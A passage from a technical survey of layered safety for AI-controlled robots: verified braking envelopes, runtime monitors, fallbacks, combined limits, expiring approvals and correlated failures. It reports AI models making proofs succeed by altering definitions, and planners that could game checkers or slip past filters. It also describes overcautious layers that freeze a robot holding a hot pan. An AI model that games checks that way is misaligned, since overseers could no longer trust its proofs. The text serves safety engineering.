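             only if d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B
           brake at B, always permitted
         then move for at most T seconds

PROVE    d > 0 after every repetition
```

The model does not specify whether the robot accelerates or brakes when both are permitted, so one proof covers every controller that takes only permitted actions, including a learned controller too complicated to analyse.

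There are infinitely many possible runs, so the proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every permitted action. Here the invariant is $d > v^2/2B$, which means that the robot has more room than it needs to brake. The proof has three steps:

1. **Start.** The model assumes that the invariant is true at the beginning.
2. **Each cycle.** If the robot brakes for $t$ seconds, it travels $vt - Bt^2/2$. Its remaining braking distance shrinks by exactly the same amount, so the invariant stays true. If it accelerates for $T$ seconds, it travels $vT + AT^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v + AT$. The condition on accelerating ensures that the remaining distance is still longer than the braking distance from this higher speed.
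3. **Safety.** A braking distance is never negative, so the invariant implies $d > 0$.

Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, accelerates at 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and decides what to do every 0.1 s. It needs 0.25 m to brake and may accelerate only if it has more than 0.41 m left. If the distance left is between those two values, it has to brake. If it decided only every 0.5 s, it would need more than 1.19 m left to accelerate.

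The program KeYmaera X checks proofs like this one. According to Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, researchers have used it to verify railway systems, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, and obstacle avoidance for ground robots. The core that must be correct for its proofs to be valid is under 2,000 lines long. A bug in the much larger automation around this core can stop KeYmaera X from finding a proof but cannot make it accept a wrong one. However, it normally relies on outside programs for arithmetic. Those calculations can also become too slow as the model grows, so a proof about an arm with seven joints would be much harder than one about a robot moving along a line.

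### Finding the envelope automatically

Working out the conditions is usually the hardest part for an engineer. CESAR, a tool by Kabra and colleagues, fills them in for a model that leaves them blank. Like the program that builds SafeTap's shield, it treats the problem as a game between the robot and an opponent. The best possible invariant describes all the states from which the robot can win.

The game may go on forever, so the tool replaces it with one that is easier to solve and at least as hard for the robot to win. In the braking example, it lets the robot only brake and merges all the cycles into one continuous stop. Solving this simpler game gives $d > v^2/2B$. The simplification excludes no safe states here, because if constant braking cannot keep the robot safe, no other choice can. If the robot has to switch between actions, the tool can consider strategies with up to a set number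 of switches. It then permits each action wherever taking it for one cycle would preserve the invariant.

As in Kim's test for barrier functions, a solution must also leave at least one permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant.

### Checking the robot against the model

Platzer illustrates the limits of these proofs with a file that models a bouncing ball. Renaming the file `car.kyx` and proving the model correct would not make any car safer. The model is also wrong for a real ball, because it assumes that the ball loses no energy when it bounces.

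ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives runtime monitors from the safety proof to detect such mismatches. One monitor checks each decision before it reaches the motors. For the braking robot, it would accept a new acceleration $a^+$ only if

$$a^+ = -B \quad \text{or} \quad \left(a^+ = A \ \text{ and } \ d > vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\right)$$

This would wrongly block a robot from coasting, because coasting is not one of the model's two actions. To allow it, an engineer would have to add coasting to the model and prove it safe.

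A second monitor compares the robot's movement with the model's equations. After $t$ seconds at acceleration $a$, the speed should be $v + at$ and the remaining distance should be $d - vt - at^2/2$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of self-driving cars, explains that the proof applies to the real system one step at a time. If the first state meets the model's assumptions and the monitor confirms that the model allows the observed change, the new state is also safe. Measurements never match the equations exactly, so a practical monitor must allow for sensor error.

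The monitor may detect a mismatch too late. Suppose the robot's wheels are greasy and it brakes at 1.2 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². It starts to brake from 1.0 m/s when it is 0.26 m from the edge, which the envelope permits. After 0.1 s its speed should be 0.80 m/s, but the monitor measures 0.88 m/s and reports a violation. The robot needs a total of 0.42 m to stop, so it goes over the edge, and the fallback cannot help because it uses the same brakes. The theorem about recovery from such violations in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) assumes that the fallback steps in as soon as the violation starts.

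The better remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model. If engineers assume only that the brakes achieve at least 1 m/s², the envelope requires 0.5 m of space at this speed, and the robot with greasy wheels stops in time. But on a clean floor, the robot keeps twice the distance it needs.

### Four meanings of "verified"

A manufacturer that advertises a "verified" robot could mean any of the following:

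| What is verified | The claim | Can a proof establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematical model | One particular controller, described in equations, never causes a collision in the modelled world | Yes, under the model's assumptions |
| The envelope | Every controller that keeps to the permitted actions is safe in the modelled world, and a permitted action always exists | Yes, under the same assumptions |
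| The monitor's code | The program on the robot's processor applies the envelope's conditions correctly | Yes, but this takes a separate proof |
| The match between model and robot | The real brakes, sensors and floor behave as the model assumes | No, although measurements can support it and a monitor can detect some mismatches |

The code needs its own proof because the envelope uses real numbers with unlimited precision, which no processor can handle directly. Near the edge of the envelope, a rounding error could make the robot accelerate when it should brake. Platzer describes VeriPhy, a series of tools that converts a verified model into machine code and proves each conversion correct. The resulting program checks and corrects the untrusted controller's actions and flags movements that do not fit the model. The proof assumes that the processor follows its specification, but processors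 sometimes have faults.

Robot software also uses the word "verification" for checks that involve no proof. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, give the example of a gripper that closes on empty air instead of a cup while every part of the system reports success. Their "SessionVerifier" checks the evidence afterwards to determine whether the robot picked up the cup. This is useful, but it happens too late to prevent an accident during the action.

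### When stopping is not safe

The braking proof works because a wheeled robot on a flat floor can stop and stay where it is. Many robots cannot do this safely:

| Situation | Effect of simply stopping | A safer state to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid in mid-step | It falls over | Standing with both feet on the ground, or kneeling |
| A drone in the air | It falls if the motors stop, and can hover only until the battery runs out | On the ground, away from people |
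| An arm holding a hot pan over a child | The pan stays above the child, and a sudden stop may spill its contents | The pan back on the stove, with the gripper open |

A simple model of balance shows why a humanoid cannot just freeze. If its centre of mass is at height $h$ and moves forward at speed $v$, the robot can come to rest without another step only if its foot reaches at least

$$v\sqrt{h/g}$$

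ahead of its centre of mass, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². At a height of 0.9 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s, this is 15 cm. If the front of the foot is only 12 cm ahead, the robot must take another step to avoid a fall. An emergency stop that cuts the power to its legs would make the fall certain.

The safer states in the table are minimal-risk states, which are stable and as low in danger as the circumstances allow. The term resembles the "minimal risk condition" of self-driving cars, which a car can reach by parking on the hard shoulder. Some risk usually remains; for example, a pan on the stove can still burn a child who reaches for it.

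To rely on such a state, engineers have to show that

- the robot can stay there until help arrives
- the fallback can get there from every state in which the decision module might switch, without causing harm on the way
- it arrives in time, before the battery runs out or the child comes too close
- the fault that triggered the switch has not disabled a sensor or motor that the fallback needs.

The braking proof shows only that the robot never collides with anything, which would also be true of a robot that held a hot pan over a child forever. A proof about a minimal-risk state must show that the robot eventually reaches that state and avoids danger until then. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the automatic method to such goals in an environment that may act as an opponent. Its envelopes let a controller repeat an action any number of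 times as long as it can still reach the goal. The robot could then wait with the pan over the counter, but only while it had a clear spot to put it down.

Reaching a minimal-risk state can take much longer than stopping. Suppose the stove and counter are 1.2 m apart and the arm carries the pan at 0.4 m/s to avoid spills. From the halfway point, it needs 1.5 s to reach either surface and perhaps another second to lower the pan. Braking at 2 m/s², the arm could stop in 0.2 s, but putting the pan down takes about 2.5 s. A child walking at 1 m/s covers 2.5 m in that time. In a small kitchen, the decision module would have to switch to the fallback as soon as the child appeared at the door.

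An F-16 about to hit the ground can almost always pull up into empty sky, but no single manoeuvre works everywhere in a kitchen, so a robot there has to work out its fallback as it goes. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that runtime checks can replace an advance proof of the fallback controller. Like a predictive filter, their decision module accepts a command only if a safe backup plan exists for the state that follows. Otherwise the robot follows the last backup plan that passed the check. In one case study, the architecture provably prevented collisions between simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

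The robot would always keep an approved plan for returning the pan to the stove or taking it to the counter, and would not move anywhere that left it with neither. But these plans depend on predictions, so if the child unexpectedly walks between the arm and the stove, the plan to return the pan there is out of date. Some Simplex designs therefore combine several fallbacks. The robot might try the counter first, then the stove, and as a last resort hold the pan level and as far from the child as it can.

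Feng and colleagues propose deliberately introducing faults and measuring how often fallback routines succeed and how long they take. For the kitchen robot, testers could cover one of its cameras halfway through each of several hundred trips and record whether the pan reached a surface, how long that took and how much water spilled.

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Proving properties of software used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks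 and that the proofs show each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 MB.

Other projects have had similar savings. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a verified translation of 1,276 statements from one proof language to another that took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof, made with frontier models and expert guidance, that covers everything a compiled Linux program does when it runs. Because the proof is about the machine code, it stays valid even if the compiler has bugs.

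Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a language model's mistakes do little harm when it writes a proof, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. A plan checker whose rules come from a language model is much less protected, because nothing automatically catches a rule with the wrong meaning.

None of these proofs concerns a robot controller. Robots would benefit most directly from proofs about the monitor's code, since a decision module is an ordinary program and probably much smaller than many of the libraries that Claude handled. AI could also propose invariants and prove envelopes, with KeYmaera X checking the result. An engineer who fits a heavier gripper could then get a new proof within hours instead of relying on the old one.

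Even if proofs became very easy to produce, it would still be uncertain whether the model matches the robot. Software already has the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe tests in which frontier AI models wrote formal models of real programs. The results scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In one case, Claude had to model a particular piece of software and essentially reproduced a specification from a well-known research paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with the software.

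An AI system can also make a theorem true by changing what the theorem means. In another of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, a model had to formalise a false calculation that starts from $3^x = 5$, and it declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the false conclusion became provable. Similarly, if an AI system set `T` to zero in the braking model, each movement would last zero seconds and the modelled robot would never get closer to the stairs. The proof would then succeed even if the envelope permitted acceleration everywhere.

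People therefore still have to read the definitions and assumptions. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, writing these clearly enough for a human to check took more of the team's effort than the proofs did. Bugs can also occur outside a proof's scope. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs of a verified program found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover.

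A proof about a robot's motion doesn't cover the floor, the brakes or the contents of the pan it carries. A theorem can establish that the robot stops in time if it brakes at 1 m/s² or more. Engineers have to test whether it brakes that hard with a full pan on a greasy floor.

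## How the layers pass information and obstruct one another

The layers of a safety stack depend on information from one another, and mismatched or outdated information can cause problems even when every layer works as designed. For example, a safety proof that assumes braking of 1 m/s² holds only if the software that sets the robot's speed limit uses the same figure. The robot may also freeze while holding a hot pan because two layers apply different rules to the same child, or act on an approval that was correct two seconds ago but no longer is.

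### The messages between layers

| Message | Example with the pan | What the receiving layer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Deny | Stop |
| Repaired plan | Put the pan at the far end of the counter | Check the new plan and carry it out |
| Numerical limit | At most 0.3 m/s while the pan is hot | Slow down and continue |
| Forbidden region | Nowhere within 1.0 m of the child | Take another path |
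| Reason for rejection | Step 3 takes a hot object into the child's area | Replace step 3 |

In the architecture of Bensalem and colleagues, the user layer passes down an approved plan, limits on quantities such as speed and force, and exclusions that can cover places, times of day or kinds of task. The operational layer may cut the plan down to the parts valid in the current surroundings, and it sets how long the robot may continue before the next checkpoint. The functional layer receives all of this and produces the motor commands.

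The form of a message affects how much the robot can still do. Kim and colleagues recommend that a monitor pass on the shape of its uncertainty, because a single risk score does not show where the risk lies. Suppose a camera locates the child to within 5 cm sideways but only 30 cm in depth. If the shield receives an ellipse with these dimensions, it adds a 30 cm margin only along the camera's line of sight. If it receives only "high uncertainty", it has to add 30 cm in every direction, which may block a gap the robot could have passed through safely.

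### Combining limits from several layers

Each layer in Bensalem and colleagues' architecture can issue its own numerical limits, called caps, and its own forbidden regions, called zones. The software combines them as

$$\text{caps}_{\text{final}} = \min_i \text{caps}_i, \qquad \text{zones}_{\text{final}} = \bigcup_i \text{zones}_i$$

When several layers limit the same quantity, the strictest limit applies, and a region is off limits if any layer forbids it. A movement that obeys the combined limits therefore obeys every layer's limits. The strictest limit is the lowest number for speed and force, but the highest for a required distance. If one layer requires 0.3 m of clearance and another requires 1.0 m, the robot must keep 1.0 m away, and taking the minimum would wrongly allow 0.3 m.

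The combined limits may also leave the robot with nothing it is allowed to do. In this map, the robot is carrying the pan to the counter and can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right:

```
          1            2            3
A         .         U table         .
B      F stove      F robot      O wet floor
C      F child      F            counter

U   user layer: no hot objects over the dining table
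O   operational layer: no driving on a wet floor
F   functional layer: keep clear of the child
```

The child has just come in, so the robot has to leave its square. The stove and the square below are also too close to the child, the table is above, and the wet floor is to the right. Each of the three layers' limits is reasonable, but together they leave the robot no permitted action. Removing any one limit would give it one.

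Crossing the table would probably do the least harm, but the union does not distinguish a scorched table from a burned child. If each region were labeled with its source and the severity of a breach, a fallback controller could use the labels to choose the least harmful option. Bensalem and colleagues activate a fallback when a layer can no longer satisfy its constraints. They acknowledge that a maximally cautious layer could block every action, and that their framework does not address this conflict between safety and usefulness.

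Changing a robot's limits during a movement is an open problem. Suppose a robot is moving at 0.8 m/s when it receives a new speed limit of 0.3 m/s. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it exceeds the limit for a quarter of a second, so a proof that assumes immediate compliance does not cover that period.

### Stacked caution

Kim and colleagues use the hot pan to show how two cautious layers can make a robot less safe. A child walks towards the robot's path while the robot is carrying the pan. The decision gate, which checks plans, applies a fixed rule against hot objects near children and rejects the plan. The robot freezes mid-movement, still holding the pan.

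In the alternative design, the monitor represents the danger as a region around the child that moves with them. Its radius reflects the risk of a burn, so the shield keeps the pan 1.0 m away instead of the 0.3 m that would be enough to avoid a collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the shield can maintain this distance. The robot slows down, takes a longer way round and puts the pan on a surface farther from the child.

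This example illustrates a design rather than reporting an experiment, and the paper does not derive the two distances. A clearance of 1.0 m from an approaching person is enough only below the speed limit of about 0.77 m/s calculated earlier. The forbidden circle is 2 m wide, so it could block the passage in a small kitchen. The robot would then still have to stop, but only because no safe route existed.

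The robot also becomes too cautious when several layers allow for the same error. Suppose the child's measured position could be wrong by 0.2 m. If the perception software, the planner and the shield each add 0.2 m, the robot keeps 0.6 m of extra distance, three times what the error requires. Listing in each message the margins it already includes would prevent this.

### Approvals that go out of date

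The scene always changes slightly between the time a layer approves a plan and the time the robot carries it out. The separation of 1.31 m calculated earlier assumes that the robot has the person's current position. If that position is 0.5 s old, someone walking at 1.6 m/s may have come 0.8 m closer, and the required separation grows to 2.11 m. Slow layers therefore cannot base a lasting approval on where people are standing.

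Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often correct approvals expire before use. They replayed recorded runs of five simulated IT systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler, and checked each approved action again eight steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the correct approvals had become wrong, depending on the system. The researchers then gave each approval an estimated lifetime:

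$$\text{lifetime in steps} = \frac{\text{distance from the limit}}{\text{recent change per step}}$$

With this rule, which also caps the lifetime, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%. The lower rates alone are not enough to show whether the rule picked out the short-lived approvals or just blocked more actions.

The rule could fail badly around people because its "recent change" is a running average in which the latest step counts for only a tenth. Suppose the child is 2.0 m away, the limit is 1.31 m and each step lasts 0.1 s. If the child has been walking towards the robot at 1 m/s for a while, the formula gives 0.69/0.1, or six full steps. If the child was standing still and has just moved the first 10 cm, the average is 1 cm per step and the remaining margin is 0.59 m. The formula then gives 59 steps, or about six seconds, unless the cap is lower, but the child reaches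 the limit in about 0.6 seconds.

Shraga and colleagues call their estimate a heuristic for this reason. A robot should instead divide by the fastest plausible change. At 1.6 m/s, an approval based on the original 2.0 m would last four steps.

Other designs use a fixed expiry time. The navigation system in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) discards a vision-language model's assessment after 1.8 s and falls back on a geometric limit alone. It counts from when the assessment becomes available, whereas Shraga and colleagues count from the original observation. If the model takes a second to answer, the image behind a "1.8-second-old" assessment is 2.8 s old. The fallback value also matters because, in the pan example, the clearance must not shrink from 1.0 m to 0.3 m when a warning expires.

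A designer can also make a verdict lose force gradually. Suppose a camera model labels an object near the path as a box, which needs 0.3 m of clearance, while a person would need 1.0 m. Until a new label arrives, the clearance could grow with the label's age $t$ in seconds:

$$d(t) = 1.0 - 0.7\,e^{-t/2}$$

The robot keeps 0.3 m at first, 0.58 m after one second and 0.74 m after two. It might never get past the box if it always assumed a person was present, but it would be unprepared for a hand that appeared between labels if it fully trusted the last one. After the label "person", however, the robot should keep the full 1.0 m until a new observation shows that the person has gone.

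Giving a controller the age of its information can help even without an expiry rule. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), a controller received fresh observations together with an older description of the scene. The controller completed 15.6% of tasks when it received the description's true age and 11.2% when it received an age of zero. The test had 960 runs per condition and measured task success, not safety.

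### Braking when a plan expires

In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, Iqbal (2026) simulated a robot that keeps driving through a building while a small language model, Qwen3-4B, interprets a corridor sign or a delivery request, which can take most of a minute on an onboard computer. Meanwhile, the robot follows its old plan until a deadline, the latest moment at which it can still brake without coming too close to a wall or to anyone's predicted position. Conformal calibration sets the size of the region around each predicted position, and the regions are larger for predictions further into the future.

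The robot brakes at the deadline whether or not the model has returned a new route. A route that arrives earlier has to pass the same clearance check, which starts from where the robot could be when it switches routes, since it keeps moving during the calculation. If the check does not finish in time, the old deadline still applies.

In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit a wall or a person while it was moving. Driving on until the deadline cut late arrivals by up to 64% compared with stopping to reason. Full reasoning reduced wrong decisions about signs from 25% to 1%. But when the onboard computer also had to process camera images, full reasoning became so slow that too many missions finished late.

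Pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the missions in the main test, and in 32% when the model ran live on the onboard computer. In the live runs, the timed check rejected two to seven times as many new plans as in the offline replay, so the robot stopped more often. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, so these contact rates are higher than they would be with most real people. The clearance check skips any moment when the robot is at rest, so it does not prevent these contacts. That may be tolerable for a slow delivery robot, but a robot holding a hot pan needs a check that covers the time after it stops.

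### Loops between the planner and the shield

A planner that has no record of a rejected movement may propose it again. In an experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the robot brakes whenever the filter rejects a movement, and the planner then searches again with the same world model. If nothing else has changed, the planner may find much the same movement, and the robot can keep braking even when there is an open path nearby.

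The researchers measure deadlock by counting a run as stopped if the robot reaches neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions. They apply this measure only to the 109 of 150 runs in which the start and goal lie on the same side of the obstacle, so an unreachable goal does not count as a deadlock. They also record how many of these runs include at least one braking action.

Explaining each refusal to the planner can reduce such repetition, as it did with SafeTap. Another method is to train the robot's model with the safety filter switched on. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the model trains with the same filter it will have in use and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. Such a model may need retraining when engineers change the filter. It could also learn to propose movements that the filter wrongly accepts, which would weaken the independence that Kim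 and colleagues want between planner and guard.

Shields can also push an arm into positions that are missing from the model's training data, as Hu and colleagues found with AEGIS. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) presents a filter that avoids this by braking along the model's intended path. In simulation, task success was 68% higher than with filters that push the robot off its path, and on real hardware it was 37% higher. However, braking along the path does not take the robot around a stationary obstacle or out of the way of an approaching child. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead trains the model on more varied demonstrations, which make it less sensitive to corrections.

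### Repairs that pass the check but miss the purpose

After repeated rejections, a planner may find a plan that satisfies the checker but not the user. If every route to the counter breaks a rule, the planner could propose leaving the pan on the stove, which breaks none. The checker can reject this plan only if the task is also written as a rule, such as `F on(pan, counter)`.

The user layer in Bensalem and colleagues' architecture includes a test that would reject a care-home plan if it left out bringing water to residents who need it. But the operational layer can later remove steps from a plan that the user layer has approved, and the shortened plan may no longer do what the caregiver wanted. Any plan that the operational layer changes should therefore go through the earlier checks again.

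Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, give a formula that helps to estimate how often retries go wrong. Their robot attempts a step up to $k$ times, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. An evaluator judges the result correctly with probability $\alpha$, and the robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports failure. The chance of ending with a real success is

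$$p^* = p\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

where $r$ is the chance that an attempt leads to a retry. Replacing $p\alpha$ with $(1-p)(1-\alpha)$ gives the chance that the evaluator accepts a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to a planner that revises its plan until a checker accepts it. With a checker that is right 90% of the time, the results are:

| Chance that each plan is good | Attempts allowed | Good plan accepted | Bad plan accepted | No plan accepted |
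|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 | 76.5% | 1.5% | 22.0% |
| 85% | 5 | 98.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1 | 18.0% | 8.0% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 5 | 53.9% | 23.9% | 22.2% |

Retries work very well on the easy task, but on the hard one they triple the chance of accepting a bad plan, and nearly a third of all accepted plans are bad. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Good feedback should make later plans better than independent attempts would be, but it could also lead the planner towards flaws that the checker does not detect.

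Wang and colleagues make such gaming harder in two ways. Their software runs the evaluator automatically after every manipulation, so the planning model cannot skip the check. It also keeps the evaluator's success condition out of the planning model's text input.

### How much task success shields cost

In several experiments, shields prevented many accidents with little loss in task performance. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports 18 real-world runs in which the shield changed 7.8% of the robot's steps. The robot completed 61.1% of its tasks and had no collisions. With the shield off, it completed the same share but collided in 27.8% of runs.

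Equal success rates can hide obstruction. A shield might save several runs from collision but stop as many others that would have succeeded, leaving the success rate unchanged. To detect this, researchers would need to report stopped runs separately, as Mootz and colleagues do. The intervention rate can also hide obstruction, because a shield that acts in only 8% of steps could still prevent the robot from ever getting through a particular doorway.

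*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports a larger test with eight combinations of robot model and simulated benchmark. A filter with access to an exact simulator raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. Task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0% in one combination and changed by no more than three points in the others. A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so these figures are closer to a best case.

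Task success was slightly lower with Agarwal's shield than without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test also could not establish that the two success rates were within three points of each other. The shield may therefore have reduced task success by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

### Reporting failures and asking a person

When a lower layer cannot continue safely, it needs to report the reason to the layers above. In Bensalem and colleagues' example, someone has rearranged the furniture in room 18 and blocked the place where the robot should deliver water. The functional layer sends the operational layer an updated obstacle map along with its report. The operational layer can then issue new constraints, and the user layer can request a new plan or notify the caregiver.

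A useful failure report identifies the part that failed. Liu and colleagues designed their robot software to attribute a failure to the planner, the model that moves the arm, the software that connects them, or the robot itself. The software's verifier can trigger replanning, but a new plan with the same grasp will not help if the gripper slipped.

Kim and colleagues suggest rejecting a plan or asking a person only when the shield signals that it cannot maintain the required distance. This avoids needless questions, but by then the robot may already be in the position shown on the map, with no permitted move and a child approaching. Bensalem and colleagues' functional layer continuously calculates how far the robot is from breaking a safety rule. The robot could use this margin to react earlier, while it still has the roughly 2.5 seconds it needs to put the pan down.

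A person may take ten seconds to reply, so the robot should ask before it lifts the pan, or put the pan somewhere safe and then ask. The question should name the limit blocking it, such as "The floor by the counter is wet. May I carry the pan over the dining table?" An adult in the household can waive the rule about the table, but no answer should allow the robot to bring the pan closer to the child.

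## How likely the layers are to fail together

The protection from several layers depends on whether they guard against the same hazard. If three layers can each stop a robot from carrying a hot pan into a child, the child gets burned only when all three fail, so anything that makes them fail together raises the risk. If each layer guards against a different hazard, one failure is enough to cause harm. In that case, failures that happen together lower the risk because they are concentrated in fewer runs.

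Most safety stacks are a mixture. For the kitchen robot, the coverage could look like this:

| Hazard | Input filter | Plan checker | Physics verifier | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks the robot to give drain cleaner to a toddler | Yes | Only with a rule about it | No | No |
| The plan takes a hot pan past a child | Possibly | Yes | Only a collision | Only if its distance allows for heat |
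| The full pan is too heavy for the arm | No | No | Yes | Only with a torque limit |
| A child walks in after the robot has set off | No | No | No | Yes |

### When every layer has to miss

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of the cases of one hazard. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the cases. Now suppose one percentage point of each layer's misses comes from a common cause, such as a scene model that lists the hot pan as cold. All three layers miss those cases. In the other 99%, each layer independently misses about 9.1%, which keeps its overall rate at 10%. Together they let through

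$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0909^3 \approx 0.0107$$

or about 1.1% of the cases, eleven times as many as before. This common-cause failure accounts for only a tenth of each layer's misses but for 93% of the cases that get past all three. More layers of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of layers | All misses independent | One percentage point from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
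| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI safety methods. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together in one in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases when their failures coincide completely. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a safeguard with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares the others' weaknesses.

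Suppose the kitchen robot has the two layers from the table, which together let through 1.8% of cases. Adding a third layer that misses only 1% of cases, all of them from the common cause, would cut the total to 1%. Adding instead a layer that misses 30% of cases, but independently of the other two, would cut the total to 0.55%.

A hazard that only one layer covers can cause more accidents than layers failing together. Suppose the second and fourth hazards in the coverage table, a planned route past a child and a child who walks in later, each arise once in 1,000 tasks, and each layer misses 10% of the hazards it covers. Three layers guard against the planned route, so it leads to about 11 accidents in a million tasks, even with the common cause. Only the shield can respond to the child who walks in later, so that hazard leads to 100.

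### When a single failure is enough

Bensalem and colleagues calculate the risk for layers that guard against different hazards. Each of the three layers in their architecture has an assume-guarantee contract, which promises a property, such as "no collision", as long as the layer's assumptions hold. A run counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold. For their care-home robot, they set the probability that each guarantee holds at 0.95 for the user layer, 0.90 for the operational layer and 0.92 for the functional layer, so in 1,000 runs the layers would fail about 50, 100 and 80 times respectively.

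In the worst case, no two failures fall in the same run, so 230 runs go wrong. This gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe run:

$$P(\text{safe}) \geq p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 = 0.770$$

In the best case, every failure of the other two layers falls in one of the operational layer's 100 bad runs, and 900 runs are safe. Independent failures would leave about 787 safe runs. The paper presents three further formulas, and there are problems with them:

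| Formula | Description in the paper | Result | What the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the probabilities, minus 2 | Lower bound | 0.770 | Lower bound |
| The same, plus the rate at which each pair fails together | Lower bound | 0.830 | Upper bound |
| The same, minus the rate at which all three fail together | Exact | 0.826 | Exact for the stated overlaps |
| $p_U \times p_{O \mid U} \times p_{F \mid OU}$ | Exact | 0.857 | Exact, but for different overlaps |

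For the second formula, Bensalem and colleagues assume that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs. They add 0.06 to the first bound to correct for runs with two failures, which the first sum counts twice. But a run in which all three layers fail belongs to three pairs, so the correction removes it three times and the formula treats it as safe. The Bonferroni inequalities, a standard result in probability, imply that stopping after the pairs can only overestimate safety. The mistake is visible in the paper's own numbers, where the "exact" value of 0.826 is below the supposed lower bound of 0.830.

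With three overlaps of 2%, the probability that a run is safe is between 0.81 and 0.83. If all three overlaps consist of the same runs, 810 of 1,000 runs are safe. If no run has three failures, 830 are safe.

The last formula multiplies conditional probabilities. The paper sets $p_{O \mid U}$, the chance that the operational layer's guarantee holds when the user layer's does, at 0.94, and the corresponding figure for the functional layer at 0.96. Two exact formulas must give the same answer for the same system, so the paper's inputs must be inconsistent. With $p_{O \mid U}$ at 0.94, the user and operational guarantees both hold in 893 of 1,000 runs, and at least one fails in the other 107. The user layer fails in 50 runs and the operational layer in 100, so they must fail together in 50 + 100 − 107 = 43 runs, not 20.

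Bensalem and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative, and the formula is sound. But a manufacturer that mixed its estimates this way could report a failure rate of 14.3% when its own data on joint failures implied 17.4%.

The paper also warns that more frequent joint failures make the second formula look better while the true risk rises. In this model, the true risk falls if each layer's own failure rate stays the same, because the same failures affect fewer runs. The warning does apply to layers that back each other up, where correlated failures raise the risk, so a stack needs both calculations.

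When the layers guard against separate hazards, the system can be no safer than its weakest layer. If sensor problems reduce the operational layer's probability to 0.75, the total cannot exceed 0.75 even if the other two perform perfectly. The starting value of 0.90 may itself be optimistic. Bensalem and colleagues base it partly on tests in which language models missed 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% when the requests were reworded to deceive them. They assume that a purpose-built checker would do better.

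### Causes that several layers share

The scene model is the most obvious common cause of failure, because almost every layer uses it. If it lists a hot pan as cold, a plan checker passes the plan and a shield keeps only the distance needed to avoid a collision, even though both work as designed. RoboGuard, which depends on an accurate world model, probably wouldn't generate a formula about heat.

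*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. It needs 0.95 m to stop, including a safety margin, but its sensors can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor. An out-of-date map shows more space, so the planner proposes a shortcut. The check on the command's meaning finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", and the motion controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. The paper, whose author heads a company in this field, calls this a silent failure because no component reports a problem. It proposes a separate check on whether the robot's information is reliable enough for the action. That check would have to use something other than the map's contents, such as the map's age or a fresh distance measurement.

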